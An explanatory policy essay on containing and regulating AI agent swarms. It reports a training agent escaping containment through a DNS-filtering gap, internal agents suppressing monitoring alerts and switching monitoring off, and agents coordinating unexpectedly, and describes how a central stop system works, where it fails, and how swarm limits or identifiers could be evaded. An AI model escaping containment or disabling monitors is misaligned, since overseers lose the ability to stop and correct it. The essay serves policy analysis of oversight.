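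An agent soon got through the new barriers. On 20 September, while training on search tasks, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that matches website names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

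OpenAI now trains these models offline and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. Communication between tasks is especially relevant here because in July it turned separate agents into a group.

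OpenAI also built a central way to halt research jobs, which it introduces in *Control Room*. An agent has to call its model before each new step, so when a person or a monitor stops a job, the servers refuse the job's next call. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store permissions briefly before checking them again. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all such calls until it works again.

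This design works for one agent or ten thousand, and researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. But it can't stop an ordinary program that an agent has left on someone else's computer, or a copy of a model running outside OpenAI. The 35 seconds also start only once someone decides to stop the job. Control Room should largely fix the problem if a broken switch caused most of September's delay, but it won't help much if staff spent those hours deciding what to do.

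The offline rule no longer applies once a model is in everyday use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, distinguishes between research, use by employees and public release. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. But as Boone notes, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

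OpenAI has also proposed a rule for individual training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls it something to work towards, because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

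In October, Anthropic decided to cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. An agent that behaves well on a copy of the web might behave differently on the real one, especially if it can tell them apart.

### A limit on swarms

Davenport bases his case for outlawing large swarms partly on work by Google DeepMind researchers. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, and argue that such arrangements depend above all on how easy monitoring is. The researchers hope that agents will monitor one another, but admit that nobody has worked out how. Davenport thinks people have to do the monitoring, so he would limit swarms to perhaps fewer than ten agents.

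A limit would address collective failure and bad ideas that spread from one agent to hundreds. It would also have prevented the Navier–Stokes run. But it would do little about criminals, who are already using swarms, as Davenport points out.

The limit would also be easy to evade. A company could divide 10,000 agents into groups of nine or fewer and give them all access to the same folder. In July OpenAI didn't need to do this, because it was officially running thousands of separate agents. If the law counted every running copy instead, it would ban any agent product with more than a few customers.

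A better rule would count how many instances can exchange information, whatever the company calls them. A company could then run many isolated agents but would have to justify connecting them. OpenAI would have found even this rule hard to follow in July, because it had not meant its agents to be able to exchange messages, but the rule would at least have given it a reason to act on the early signs that they could.

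### Liability for unsupervised loops

Newport wants "stringent liability standards" for any illegal or damaging activity by prompt loops, his name for agents. He doesn't say whether he means strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Either standard would apply to unauthorised action by one agent or a thousand.

One of Newport's readers objected that long-running agents can do things other systems can't, and that people can't approve every request to a model. This is a good argument against Newport's advice that companies stop such experiments, but a weaker one against liability, because a liable company could still run agents wherever it expected the benefit to exceed the damage. Liability would add little to the cost of running a swarm that works on a proof offline, but a swarm with access to strangers' computers might become too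 expensive to insure.

Companies could evade a law that applied only to "unsupervised" loops. The invoice company could pay a clerk to click "approve" a thousand times a day and call the agent supervised. Mitchell and colleagues' case against fully autonomous agents has a similar problem of definition. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by making companies liable for the damage their AI causes, however closely someone was supervising it.

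Liability still works only if someone can find the company responsible. If investigators trace one incident in four, and companies pay exactly for the damage traced to them, they pay on average for only a quarter of the harm they cause. Even perfect tracing isn't enough when the damage is greater than the company can pay.

### Identifiers and activity records

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed measures that would make tracing easier. An agent identifier would show a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI, and could include the name of the person or company responsible. An activity log would record what the agent received and did. Chan and colleagues also considered monitoring agents in real time.

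These measures would interfere little with useful work, because they don't limit how many agents a company runs or what they do. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. The invoice agent's log would contain customers' bank details and their explanations for not paying, and whoever stored many such logs would know a great deal about other people's business.

Relabelling a swarm as separate agents wouldn't avoid the requirement, since each agent would still need an identifier. The easier way to avoid it is to leave the identifier off, which anyone running a downloaded model can do. Banks and websites could refuse agents without one, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. The July attackers broke in with stolen login details, so they would be unlikely to have given an accurate identifier.

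OpenAI had logs of most of what the July agents did, but the people in charge didn't grasp their importance in time. Logs are more useful for prevention if someone checks them for unexpected contact between agents while the agents are still running.

Bariach and Law argue that safety depends on the world agents share. If they are right, it makes sense to write rules for the places where agents meet, such as the freeze on debts that could have saved the manufacturer with twenty creditors. Neither a limit on swarms nor identifiers would have saved it, because each supplier ran a single agent and openly demanded money it was owed. Liability probably wouldn't have helped either, since demanding payment of a debt is normally lawful.
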